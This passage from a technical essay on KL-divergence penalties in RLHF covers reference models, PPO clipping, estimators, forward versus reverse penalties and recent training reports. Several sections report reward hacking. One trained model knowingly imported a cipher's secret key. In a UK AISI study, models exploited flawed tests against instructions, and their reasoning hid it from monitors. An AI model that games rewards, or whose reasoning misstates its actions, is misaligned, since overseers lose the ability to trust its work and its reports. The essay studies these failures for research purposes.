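| Last checkpoint | Skills from the latest stage of training | It has abilities that earlier models lack |
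| Moving average of recent policies | A steady pace of change | New comparisons can keep up with the policy |
| Policy that wrote the current samples | Small updates | Training is unstable far from it |

Staying near the sampling policy has a purpose separate from the five reasons. The training algorithm uses responses from the sampling policy, a slightly earlier version of the current policy, to estimate how an update will change the average reward. These estimates become unreliable once the current policy has moved far from that version, even if every reward is correct.

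Keeping the model readable is a reason to stay close to whichever model auditors have tested longest, which may be a public release from several stages earlier. If the concern is exploits, it makes more sense to stay close to a model that rarely uses them, usually one from before reinforcement learning could make them common.

In a first round of RLHF, the same SFT model may be the starting point, the source of the responses that people compared, and the model that auditors have tested. Later in training, these may be different models. Once people have compared the current policy's responses and the developer has retrained the reward model on those comparisons, staying near the current policy helps keep the reward model accurate. But the current policy may already have learned some exploits, which is a reason to stay near the original SFT model instead. The abilities worth keeping can also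 be spread over several models. If SFT has damaged a model's translation, a penalty for moving away from the SFT model preserves the damage, while a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model would protect translation but discourage the model from following instructions.

### Limiting each step and limiting the total

PPO, the algorithm behind much of RLHF, limits each step by clipping. For every token in a sampled response, it divides the token's current probability by its probability under the policy that generated the sample. It multiplies this ratio by the advantage, which measures how much better the response scored than expected. Once the ratio leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further in the same direction doesn't increase PPO's objective. For example, if a token in a good response had a probability of 0.50, raising it above 0.60 has no further benefit until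 the next batch of samples.

The clip doesn't pull the policy back, and each new batch re-centres the band on the current policy. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, work out how such steps accumulate in an idealised case where each update maximises the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the latest policy. As with repeated reference resets, t updates have the same result as a single update with a coefficient of τ/t. In the three-response example with τ at 10, each update moves the policy by less than 0.01 nats, but after 50 updates C has a probability of 99.9% and the policy is 4.6 nats from the base model. Limiting each step slows the policy's movement without limiting how far it eventually goes. This can keep training stable and allow time to update the reward model, but it can't keep the policy near a prior or stop a rare exploit from becoming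 common.

### References that move

ProRL, a recipe for long reinforcement learning runs, periodically resets the reference to the current policy as a compromise, and the penalty then limits movement from there. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, credit these resets with solving the performance problem that had led other developers to drop the penalty. They also cite ProRL as evidence that the penalty still prevents overfitting and keeps long runs stable.

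Resetting the reference is equivalent in theory to lowering β, but Ackermann and colleagues found that it can improve results when the reward model is flawed. However, resets also weaken the protection against exploits. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million exploit, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 uses the exploit in about 2% of responses. If the developer then resets the reference to that policy and trains to the new optimum at the same β, the share rises to 99.8%.

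Lost abilities cause a similar problem. If the policy forgets how to translate before a reset, the penalty will hold it near a model that can't translate after the reset. Developers who use resets should therefore test for lost skills and new exploits before each one.

Using a moving average of the policy as the reference model avoids sudden resets. After each update, the reference's parameters shift slightly towards the policy's. If they move 1% of the way each time, about half of the reference comes from the last 69 versions of the policy. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses this kind of reference. Staying close to it penalises rapid change, but a policy that keeps moving slowly in one direction can still end up arbitrarily far from where it started.

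### Combining the two limits

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) argues that the usual combination of limits is too restrictive. A KL penalty holds the policy near the initial model π0, while PPO's clip holds it near the latest policy π_t. As π_t moves away from π0, fewer policies are close to both, so training can't reach some policies that would earn a high reward. This is partly an objection to limiting the total distance from π0 at all, since such a limit is meant to keep training from reaching distant policies.

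They replace the two separate limits with a single objective:

average advantage − β · [ α·KL(π || π0) + (1 − α)·KL(π || π_t) ]

The number α, between 0 and 1, divides the penalty between the two references. He and colleagues prove that the two terms act like a single penalty for moving away from a blended reference model, proportional to π0^α · π_t^(1−α). At α = 1 the reference is fixed at π0, and at α = 0 it is π_t, so the penalty limits only the size of each step.

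The formula also determines where training ends up. If the rewards stay fixed and each update is exact, repeated updates converge to

π(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp( r(y)/(αβ) )

This is the optimum of the ordinary penalised objective with a coefficient of αβ. The researchers used β = 0.05 and α = 0.1, which gives a coefficient of 0.005. The combined objective therefore still limits total drift, but ten times more weakly than β alone would, and the policy approaches the limit gradually. This holds only roughly in practice, because their algorithm rescales the advantages in every batch.

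DAR is a form of weighted SFT. The current policy π_t writes several responses to each prompt, and DAR trains on them with weights of (π0/π_t)^α · exp(advantage/β), up to a cap. High-scoring responses get more weight, and responses that are much more likely under the current policy than under the initial model π0 get less.

The researchers trained Qwen2-7B to summarise posts and to be helpful and harmless in conversation, using a larger language model to score responses. GPT-4-Turbo picked DAR's responses over the initial model's 92.4% of the time on average, compared with 85.2% for GRPO's and 78.8% for PPO's. Most of DAR's lead over GRPO came from summaries (98.3% against 83.0%), and the two were almost level on harmlessness.

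Weighted SFT may explain part of this lead. When the researchers optimised the combined objective with a more conventional reinforcement learning method, training became unstable and the reward collapsed. Adding both penalties to PPO gives a cleaner test, and these models beat standard PPO in 59% to 60% of helpfulness comparisons. The researchers also plot reward against KL divergence, but they measure DAR's divergence from its blended reference, which moves with the policy, so DAR looks closer to its starting point than it is.

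Lowering α improved the scores and lengthened the responses. At α = 0, which removes the fixed reference, the model wrote needlessly long responses, and 8% of them never reached an end marker. Limiting each step was not enough to prevent reward hacking in this experiment, where a language model supplied the reward.

### How reasoning models lost the penalty

GRPO originally included a KL penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, and Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 was trained with this version. Many developers of reasoning models have since removed the penalty, which tests the reasons for using it on a large scale but without good controls.

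*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is an influential early case for dropping the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. It argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far, but learning long chains of reasoning can move a model a long way, so the penalty is unnecessary. This is a good reason to expect the penalty to interfere with learning, but it doesn't show that the movement is harmless.

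DAPO raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition to 50%, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. The developers list how much each of their other changes contributed, such as a different treatment of overlong answers, but not the effect of removing the penalty. Their result shows that a model can learn well without the penalty, but not how much removing it helped.

The developers also saw the loss of variety that the argument for a prior predicts. In early runs with plain PPO and GRPO, the responses to some prompts became nearly identical. They partly blamed the clip. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one batch, while a token at 0.9 can become almost certain. Raising the limit to 1.28 let the probabilities of rare tokens rise further and increased variety.

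*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, also omits the KL term and cites the model GLM-4.5 as a precedent. The institute trained a 32-billion-parameter model with SFT, then DPO, then 750 steps of reinforcement learning, which it later extended to 2,300. The table shows the model's scores after each stage.

| Test | SFT | DPO | 750 steps | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
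| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The model improved greatly at mathematics and instruction following, and its broad knowledge did not decline much. But its chat score lost all the gains from DPO, and its factual recall fell below its level after SFT. A penalty for moving away from the DPO model might have prevented some of these losses. However, there was no matching run with a penalty to test this, and the 7-billion-parameter model's chat score rose slightly during reinforcement learning.

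*GLM-5* (2026), the report on GLM-4.5's successor, removed the KL term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". The rewards in that stage were pass-or-fail judgements on mathematics, science and programming problems.

They also found that training for one goal after another wore away earlier skills. Their remedy was a final stage in which the last checkpoints of earlier stages serve as teachers. The policy writes responses to prompts from each teacher's own training, and every token receives an advantage of

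log( teacher's probability / policy's probability )

This is the negative of the log-ratio, so its average over the policy's responses is minus the reverse KL from the teacher. So GLM-5's developers had removed the KL penalty from reasoning training, then added a stage that trained on KL alone. They used several reference models instead of one, and applied each to prompts that called for its skills. Preserving abilities was still a reason to stay close, but one fixed reference was a poor way to preserve them.

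Lambert reports that the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Descriptions of such recipes can seem to conflict because "KL penalty" can also mean a penalty for moving away from the latest sampling policy, which needs no fixed reference. Closed laboratories publish little about their training, and DAPO's developers complain that the reports on OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 conceal key details. The trend away from the penalty is therefore known only among developers who publish their methods.

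Removing the KL penalty doesn't always work. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without it, and that setting the penalty's coefficient β to 0.0001 solved the problem. At that value, a gain of 1 in reward offsets 10,000 nats of divergence, so the penalty hardly changes which policy is best. It probably helped by damping unstable updates.

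### Staying close to the policy that wrote the samples

Large training systems usually generate responses with one program and compute updates with another. Even with identical parameters, the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because they do the arithmetic differently. The samples may also come from a version of the policy that is several updates old. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a few tokens with large discrepancies can then dominate an update.

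Such discrepancies disrupted the training of GLM-5, a model that attends at each position to only the 2,048 earlier tokens it rates most relevant. When the software chose these tokens with a fast method whose results could vary between runs, performance fell drastically after only a few training steps. A slower method that always made the same choice fixed the problem. The policy can't have had much time to drift from its base model, so a penalty on that drift would not have addressed the cause.

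Developers now often handle these discrepancies by masking, which means leaving a token out of the update. GLM-5 uses a method called IcePop, which divides the training program's probability for each token by the generating program's. GLM-5's version keeps the token if this ratio is between 0.5 and 2 and drops it otherwise, whereas PPO's clip caps the ratio at the edge of its band. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) combines a clip with a mask of this kind. Training was more stable with the combination than with a plain loss that reweights samples by their probability ratio, and the model went on improving past 75 iterations.

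Ratios can be misleading for rare tokens. A change from 0.001 to 0.003 triples a token's probability but barely affects what the model writes, while a change from 0.90 to 0.75 matters more and has a ratio of only 0.83. DPPO, another recent method, therefore uses an estimate of total variation to decide which tokens to mask. It treats each choice as one between the sampled token and everything else, so the estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. With a limit of 0.1, DPPO keeps the rare token and masks the common one.

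*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used DPPO to train models that work through a computer's command line. Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. The instability grew when tasks took more than 10 turns, and it didn't appear in pilot experiments with fewer than 5. Computing the model's final layer at higher precision reduced the mismatch between the two programs. Switching from GRPO to DPPO and sampling 32 responses per prompt also made collapse less severe.

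They also tried a small KL penalty. It made collapse milder but led to lower reward than in runs without it, so their final recipe sets β to 0. This fits the idea that the main problem was drift from the sampling policy. A penalty towards a fixed reference slows all movement, including useful movement, while a mask removes only the tokens with large discrepancies.

However, the comparison is brief and covers only the reward during training. In a later audit, a language model classified 76% of the original tasks as having tests too weak to ensure a correct solution, and another 11% as leaking the answer. Some of the extra reward earned without the penalty may therefore have come from wrong solutions that passed the tests.

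Masking also takes less memory and computation than a fixed reference model, which has to stay in memory and process every response again. The generating program already computes the probability of each token it samples, so the developer only has to store these numbers.

### Which reasons remain when a program checks the answer

The concern about inaccurate reward models doesn't apply when a program supplies the whole reward, but few general-purpose assistants are trained entirely this way. After its reasoning stage, GLM-5 went through a general stage that combined fixed rules with reward models and language-model judges. Its developers warn that reward models are prone to exploitation. They also found that optimising on model-written responses alone tends to produce verbose, formulaic text, so they added responses by human experts as examples of style. These examples do some of what a prior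 would do, without a reference model.

The audit of Ivison and colleagues' tasks shows that exploits remain a concern. In one test, their trained model was supposed to break a cipher but instead imported the secret key from the cipher's code. Its reasoning described this as cheating, but it submitted the answer anyway. The answer scored zero, though a weaker test might have accepted it. Even so, dropping the penalty gives up little protection against such exploits, because the usual values of β are too small to suppress them.

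A reliable checker doesn't remove the other three reasons, and the usual benchmarks test them poorly. DAPO's main result is average accuracy over 32 attempts, and a model that writes the same correct solution every time can get a perfect score. Kruszewski and colleagues' theorem prover looked better without a penalty until they gave it many attempts per problem. None of these recipes includes a test of whether an auditor could work out what training had changed.

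The evidence on forgetting is mixed. Olmo 3 lost chat quality, but Ivison and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model improved on tasks outside its training, though these were close to what it had practised. Its score on competition mathematics with command-line access rose from 73% to 91%, and on repairing real software from 44% to 54%.

Training without a penalty still involves other restraints. On-policy training tends to stay fairly close to the base model on its own, and clips and masks slow the drift further. In one unpenalised run that Lambert presents, the KL divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing. Ivison and colleagues tested their models every 100 steps and kept the version that did best on a separate benchmark, so a late collapse did less damage.

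These successes show that reinforcement learning can reach high scores on checkable tasks without a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference. They don't show that distance from the base model is harmless, because the models may not have moved far and the developers mostly tested the skills they were training. Published recipes are also more likely to come from runs that worked. A fairer test would train the same model with and without the penalty until both versions reached the same score, then compare how varied their answers are, how well they kept their older skills and how often they cheat.

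## On which prompts and tokens should the penalty act, and how strongly?

A developer who keeps a KL penalty still has to choose the direction of the divergence, where the penalty enters the training objective, how strong it is, and which prompts and tokens it covers. The five reasons for staying close often favour different choices. Some popular settings also penalise something other than what their users intend.

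### Which direction to penalise

The reverse KL mainly punishes responses that the base model rarely writes, and the forward KL punishes the loss of ones that it often writes. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward KL penalty leads to a different optimal policy:

π(y) = β·π0(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to one. In the three-response example, the two penalties give:

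| Response | Reward | Base model | Reverse, β = 1 | Forward, β = 1 | Reverse, β = 0.5 | Forward, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| B | 1 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| C | 3 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The forward penalty does much less to limit C, the response that the base model almost never writes. It depends only on how much probability A and B lose, and it increases more when A loses probability, so A stays more common than B despite its lower reward.

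The forward KL therefore provides poor protection against exploits. The earlier exploit appears in one in a million base-model responses and earns 1 more than honest work. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy uses it 2% of the time under a reverse penalty and 90% of the time under a forward one. Cutting honest work from nearly 100% to 10% raises the forward KL by only 2.3 nats, however rare the exploit was in the base model. A forward penalty also lets the policy make much more use of a correct solution that the base model rarely finds, which is an advantage when the reward is reliable.

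The forward penalty is better at preserving old responses. At β = 0.01, its optimal policy still gives A a probability of about 0.2%, while under the reverse penalty that probability is below one in 10¹²⁸. But the policy can still collapse onto one strategy under the forward penalty. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that if one strategy's reward exceeds every other's by some gap, the total probability of the others is at most β divided by that gap. With a gap of 0.1 and β at 0.001, that total is at most 1%.

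Experiments disagree about which direction of the KL penalty works better. *The Choice of Divergence* reports that a forward penalty improved accuracy with both single and multiple attempts, and that performance held up well on tasks outside the training data. It compares the penalty to rehearsal because the model keeps training on the reference model's solutions. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the reverse KL did better on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, probably because the forward KL kept the model's choices more random than was useful. These results are compatible if the first task rewarded variety more than the second, but neither establishes a general rule.

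SFT also minimises a forward KL, and it usually causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. It trains the policy to cover the demonstrations, which, as Lambert explains, can pull probability away from what the policy knew before. A forward penalty instead trains the policy to cover the reference model's own responses, which include the old knowledge if the prompts call for it.

### In the reward or in the loss

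The original RLHF recipe includes the penalty in the reward. It subtracts β times the log-ratio from each response's score and treats the result as a fixed number. GRPO instead adds an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss, which training minimises, and differentiates through that estimate. The two methods can push the policy in different directions, even though they look interchangeable.

Let δ be the reference model's probability for a response divided by the policy's. Three estimators of the reverse KL are common, and Liu and colleagues trace their use to a 2020 blog post by John Schulman:

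- k1 = −log δ, which is the log-ratio
- k2 = ½·(log δ)²
- k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

k1 and k3 both equal the exact divergence when averaged over the policy's responses. At the β = 1 optimum in the three-response example, each averages 0.30 nats, while k2 averages 0.47. Developers often prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less between samples when the two models are close.

A good estimate of the divergence can still give a bad estimate of its gradient. For any estimator k, the full gradient has two parts:

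gradient of E[k] = E[ gradient of k ] + E[ k · gradient of log π ]

The penalty's gradient has two parts: the change in the estimate for a given response, and the change in how often the policy writes that response. A penalty in the loss includes only the first part, because the software cannot differentiate through the sampling, while a penalty in the reward includes only the second.

For k1, the first part averages to zero because it pushes every sampled response down equally hard, and the probabilities must add up to one. Putting k1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while putting it in the loss gives only noise. Liu and colleagues also prove that k2 in the loss has the same gradient as k1 in the reward, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence.

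The table shows how hard each version pushes down on a response. Negative numbers push its probability up.

| Response | k1 in reward, or k2 in loss | k3 in loss | k1 in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.52 | −0.69 | 1 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.38 | 1 |
| C | 2.48 | 0.92 | 1 |
| One that is now a million times as likely | 13.8 | 1.00 | 1 |
| One that is now a thousandth as likely | −6.9 | −999 | 1 |

When k3 is used in the loss, as in GRPO, the push against an overused response never exceeds 1, while the push to restore a neglected one can be very large, as with a forward KL. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the gradient is exactly that of a forward KL at each token, computed on text the policy has written.

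GRPO's penalty may therefore protect against exploits much less than the reverse KL formula suggests. If a response were a single token and the rewards were not rescaled, the one-in-a-million exploit would reach a probability of 90% at β = 0.1, instead of the 2% given by the formula.

In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) found these errors in several open-source projects. They also point out that some implementations treat each token separately. These implementations compute only part of the gradient, because they leave out how an early token can lead the policy into text where it diverges greatly from the reference model.

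#### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, with β set to 0.5. Training with k1 in the loss was almost indistinguishable from training without a penalty, as the theory predicts. Both k2 and k3 in the loss restrained the policy, but k2 kept it closer to the reference model and made rewards and response lengths steadier.

Shah and colleagues compared four versions of the penalty on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with β from 0.05 to 1. Using k1 in the loss made training unstable at several settings. Using k3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every setting, probably because k3 is positive even for responses that have become less likely than under the base model. A response that is now a thousandth as likely has a k3 of about 992, and subtracting this from its reward makes it even less likely.

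The other two versions were stable, and k1 in the reward did better on all five tests for both models. The table gives Qwen's percentage accuracy after training on mathematics.

| Test | k1 in reward, β = 0.05 | k3 in loss, β = 0.05 | k1 in reward, β = 0.1 | k3 in loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.0 | 61.3 | 61.4 | 58.8 |
| MATH2 | 36.4 | 33.7 | 34.6 | 32.0 |
| College physics | 50.8 | 42.9 | 41.9 | 35.0 |
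| College chemistry | 43.1 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 28.6 |
| College biology | 64.7 | 52.5 | 51.7 | 42.5 |

The researchers attribute the difference to the biased gradient. But k3 at β = 0.05 performed almost exactly like k1 at β = 0.1, so k3 may have restrained the model more strongly in this setting. Lower values of β also gave higher accuracy with both versions during training. The experiment is good evidence against the two unstable versions, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the biased gradient and how much from too strong a penalty.

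The penalty was more useful when the samples came from an older version of the policy. With responses up to ten updates old, training was unstable without a penalty, but both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept it stable with a β of only 0.005.

With old samples, the penalty must also be weighted by the probability ratio that PPO applies to the advantage. A penalty in the reward gets this weighting automatically, but Liu and colleagues report that developers usually omit it for penalties in the loss. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights that each version needs.

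### A fixed strength or a target distance

A developer can fix β and let the policy settle wherever the reward takes it, or fix the distance and let β vary. Ziegler and colleagues chose the second for some of their experiments because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. After each batch, their controller updated β as follows:

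error = (current KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

Suppose the target is 8 nats and the policy has reached 12. The error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. β doubles after about 35 batches if the policy stays too far from the base model, and shrinks at a similar rate if the policy stays too close.

According to Lambert, an early version of PPO doubled or halved its penalty to stay near a target. Most developers who keep the penalty have since gone back to a small fixed β.

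A target distance suits a frozen reward model, whose accuracy limits how far the policy can safely move. But it is risky when the concern is exploits, because the controller lowers β whenever the policy's distance from the base model is below the target, even if the only remaining ways to earn more reward are exploits.

In the one-in-a-million example, a fixed β of 0.1 holds the exploit to 2% of responses. If the exploit is the only way to earn more reward, a controller with a target of 10 nats lowers β to about 0.067, and the exploit rises to about 76%. A developer worried about exploits should therefore set a minimum β, even if a controller adjusts β above it.

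One problem with a fixed β is that its effect depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that its scores on the base model's responses had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Standard GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt's group of responses by that group's standard deviation. With a pass-or-fail reward, this doubles the reward on a prompt that the policy solves half the time and multiplies it by ten on a prompt that it solves 1% of the time.

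If the penalty is in the loss, it isn't rescaled with the reward. A β of 0.1 then acts like 0.05 on the first prompt and 0.01 on the second, so the penalty is weakest on the hardest problems, where exploits are most likely to outnumber correct solutions. Putting the penalty in the reward before the rescaling avoids this, because the two are then scaled together.

### Weakening the penalty where the base model is unsure

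The ordinary penalty treats changes the same way whether the base model was certain or unsure of the token. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) argue in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* that the penalty should be weaker where the base model was unsure.

They tested this on addition, first training an 85-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture to add numbers of up to N digits, writing out every step. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add numbers one or two digits longer, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. The model tended to fail at a few steps where it treated a long number as if it were shorter. A mistake at one of these "critical tokens" always led to a wrong answer, and the base model was noticeably less certain there than elsewhere.

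Their method multiplies the log-ratio at each token by

( (H_max − H) / H_max )^k

H is the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability across tokens. H_max is the largest value H can take. The weight is 1 when the base model is certain and 0 when it gives every token the same probability. A larger exponent k reduces the penalty faster as uncertainty grows. If the expression in brackets is 0.87 and k is 10, the token gets about a quarter of the full penalty.

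A model trained on up to seven digits and then on eight learned significantly better with this version than with the standard penalty. The probability of the right choice at critical tokens rose and stayed high, whereas with the standard penalty it often fell back to its starting level. The benefit held across a wide range of exponents.

The evidence comes from one small model and a task with only a few kinds of mistake. The method also doesn't help where the base model is confidently wrong, because those tokens keep the full penalty. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of certainty doesn't account for overconfidence.

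Methods for larger reasoning models use a similar idea. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) finds that low-entropy tokens mostly carry facts or complete words. It keeps these tokens close to their original distribution and constrains high-entropy tokens less. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also strengthens the penalty on low-entropy tokens, but mainly to stop the policy from losing the variety it still has on those tokens.

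*Beyond Entropy* (2026) objects that high entropy mostly reflects uncertainty and doesn't show which direction is worth exploring. The base model may be just as uncertain when choosing between an honest approach and an exploit as when choosing between two honest approaches. If the reward is flawed, relaxing the penalty at high-entropy tokens can therefore help the model learn exploits as well as honest approaches. This makes entropy-based token weights better suited to preserving abilities than to preventing exploits.

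### Preserving only the correct answers

A penalty can also distinguish between responses. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from researchers at Meituan and Nanyang Technological University, starts from the fact that a model's wrong answers are not worth preserving. If the base model is right with probability q, the forward KL splits into three parts:

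KL(π0 || π) = KL(accuracy of π0 || accuracy of π) + q·KL(π0⁺ || π⁺) + (1 − q)·KL(π0⁻ || π⁻)

The plus signs mark each model's distribution over correct answers, and the minus signs mark its distribution over wrong ones. The first part penalises the model for becoming more accurate, and the third penalises it for changing its mix of mistakes. The CoKL method keeps only KL(π0⁺ || π⁺), which preserves how the base model divides its probability among correct answers.

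Suppose that in the three-response example, B and C are correct and A is wrong. At β = 1, the best policy under an ordinary penalty is right about 54% of the time with the reverse KL and 55% with the forward KL. With CoKL, the best policy at any β is the filtered model, which is always right.

The researchers emphasise that ordinary penalties always leave some wrong answers at the optimum. This hardly matters with the reverse KL at usual strengths, since the error rate in this example is about 0.01% at β = 0.1. With the forward KL, it is still almost 7%.

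CoKL applies its penalty to prompts from the old task. The reference model first answers these prompts, and the developer saves the answers that a checker accepts. During training on the new task, one term in the loss makes the saved answers more likely. A second term makes the current policy's own correct answers to the same prompts less likely, so that the first term doesn't just raise overall accuracy.

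The table shows results for Qwen3 models trained on mathematics and then on general chat. For mathematics, 100 means the model kept everything it had learned, and 0 means it forgot as much as a model trained without a penalty. For chat, 0 is the score before chat training and 100 is the score of the model trained without a penalty.

| Penalty | Maths, 0.6B | Maths, 1.7B | Maths, 4B | Chat, 0.6B | Chat, 1.7B | Chat, 4B |
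|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse KL | 68.4 | 26.4 | −340.1 | 85.2 | 101.8 | 78.3 |
| Forward KL | 70.9 | 72.9 | 45.3 | 92.6 | 98.1 | 101.7 |
| Forward KL, correct answers only | 73.6 | 73.3 | 43.1 | 94.7 | 98.4 | 103.7 |
| CoKL | 72.4 | 75.1 | 45.8 | 100.5 | 101.5 | 104.0 |

Most of the improvement over the reverse KL comes from switching to the forward KL. Ignoring wrong answers adds at most about three points in mathematics, and CoKL otherwise helps mainly with learning to chat, especially for the smallest model. The −340 means that the 4B model forgot far more with a reverse penalty than with none, although this scale exaggerates differences if the unpenalised model forgot little.

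Removing the term that rehearses saved answers lowered the 1.7B model's mathematics score from 75.1 to 3.9. Rehearsal therefore accounts for most of the preserved performance, much as pretraining text did for InstructGPT.

CoKL needs a reliable checker for the abilities it protects, so it can't protect many of the qualities that people value in a chatbot. If the checker accepts an exploit as correct, CoKL preserves the exploit's share of accepted answers. And because CoKL ignores rejected answers, it can't limit the harm that a new kind of wrong answer might do.

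### When the penalty makes reasoning less faithful

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. A penalty for moving away from the reference model helps keep it in ordinary, readable language. But readable reasoning is useful to a monitor only if it reflects what the model is doing.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the two can conflict. In *Preliminary investigation*, they trained models on programming problems that the models could solve less than 2% of the time, and rewarded them for passing the tests. The tests had known flaws, which the instructions told the models not to exploit. The models learned to exploit them anyway, both with and without a KL penalty.

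The penalty, with β at 0.02, made the models' reasoning less faithful. The researchers call reasoning unfaithful when it doesn't match the output, for example when a model exploits a test after reasoning only about an honest solution. Olmo-3-32B's reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty across three random seeds. For Qwen-2.5-32B, trained with one seed, the share of unfaithful reasoning was about 70% without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

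Their preferred explanation is that the reference model usually reasons about honest solutions, so any mention of an exploit is penalized. If the model can carry out the exploit without writing about it, mentioning it earns no extra reward to offset the penalty. A β of 0.02 is far too low to prevent an exploit that increases reward, but even a weak penalty can determine what the model writes when the reward doesn't depend on that text.

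Applying the penalty to the output tokens but not the reasoning tokens roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. One sentence in the post describes this run as penalising only the reasoning, but this appears to be a slip, since the summary, section heading and figure caption all specify the output. The partial improvement supports the researchers' explanation, but also suggests that the penalty on reasoning tokens is not the only cause of the unfaithfulness.

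Models that exploited the tests and described it openly were reasoning faithfully, but they showed about three times as much misaligned behaviour in other evaluations. The researchers suggest that reasoning openly about exploits may lead a model to absorb the bad behaviour more deeply.

The experiments are small, and the same few easy exploits worked on every problem. A harder exploit might require written reasoning, and the reward would then favour reasoning that describes it. The researchers also don't know whether leading companies use such penalties. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat low KL divergence on reasoning tokens as a sign of honesty. A developer who exempts those tokens from the penalty should check separately that the reasoning stays readable.

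### What each reason calls for

No single setting serves all five reasons, but a developer can combine several settings. For example, a forward penalty on old-task prompts can protect abilities while a reverse penalty on the new task's outputs discourages exploits. The table gives the choices that the theory and experiments support best. The last row is the most speculative, because nobody has tested whether any penalty makes fine-tuning easier to audit.

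| Reason for staying close | Reference model | Prompts | Tokens | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base model is a prior | The model with the most useful information that the reward lacks, often the SFT model | The training prompts | All, because the prior covers whole responses | Reverse | A fixed β that reflects trust in the reward, near zero for a reliable checker |
| It has abilities worth keeping | The latest checkpoint that still has them | Prompts that call for those abilities | Those in correct answers, especially where the reference model is rightly certain | Forward | The lowest β at which scores on old tasks hold up |
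| The reward model is accurate only nearby | The model that wrote the compared responses, updated when the reward model is retrained | The prompts that the reward model scores | All that it scores | Reverse, preferably with a chi-squared penalty | A target distance that grows slowly with the number of comparisons |
| Distance allows exploits | A model that rarely uses them, usually from before reinforcement learning | Those where exploits are possible, especially hard ones | Outputs and actions, but not reasoning; for agents, also the states they reach | Reverse, or a cap on each response's probability ratio | A fixed β high enough to keep known exploits rare, with no automatic lowering |
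| Small changes are easier to read | The model that auditors know best | Ordinary prompts and those where a failure would do harm | Outputs, with a preference for a few large changes over many slight ones | Unknown; the log-ratio is useful as a record either way | Unknown |
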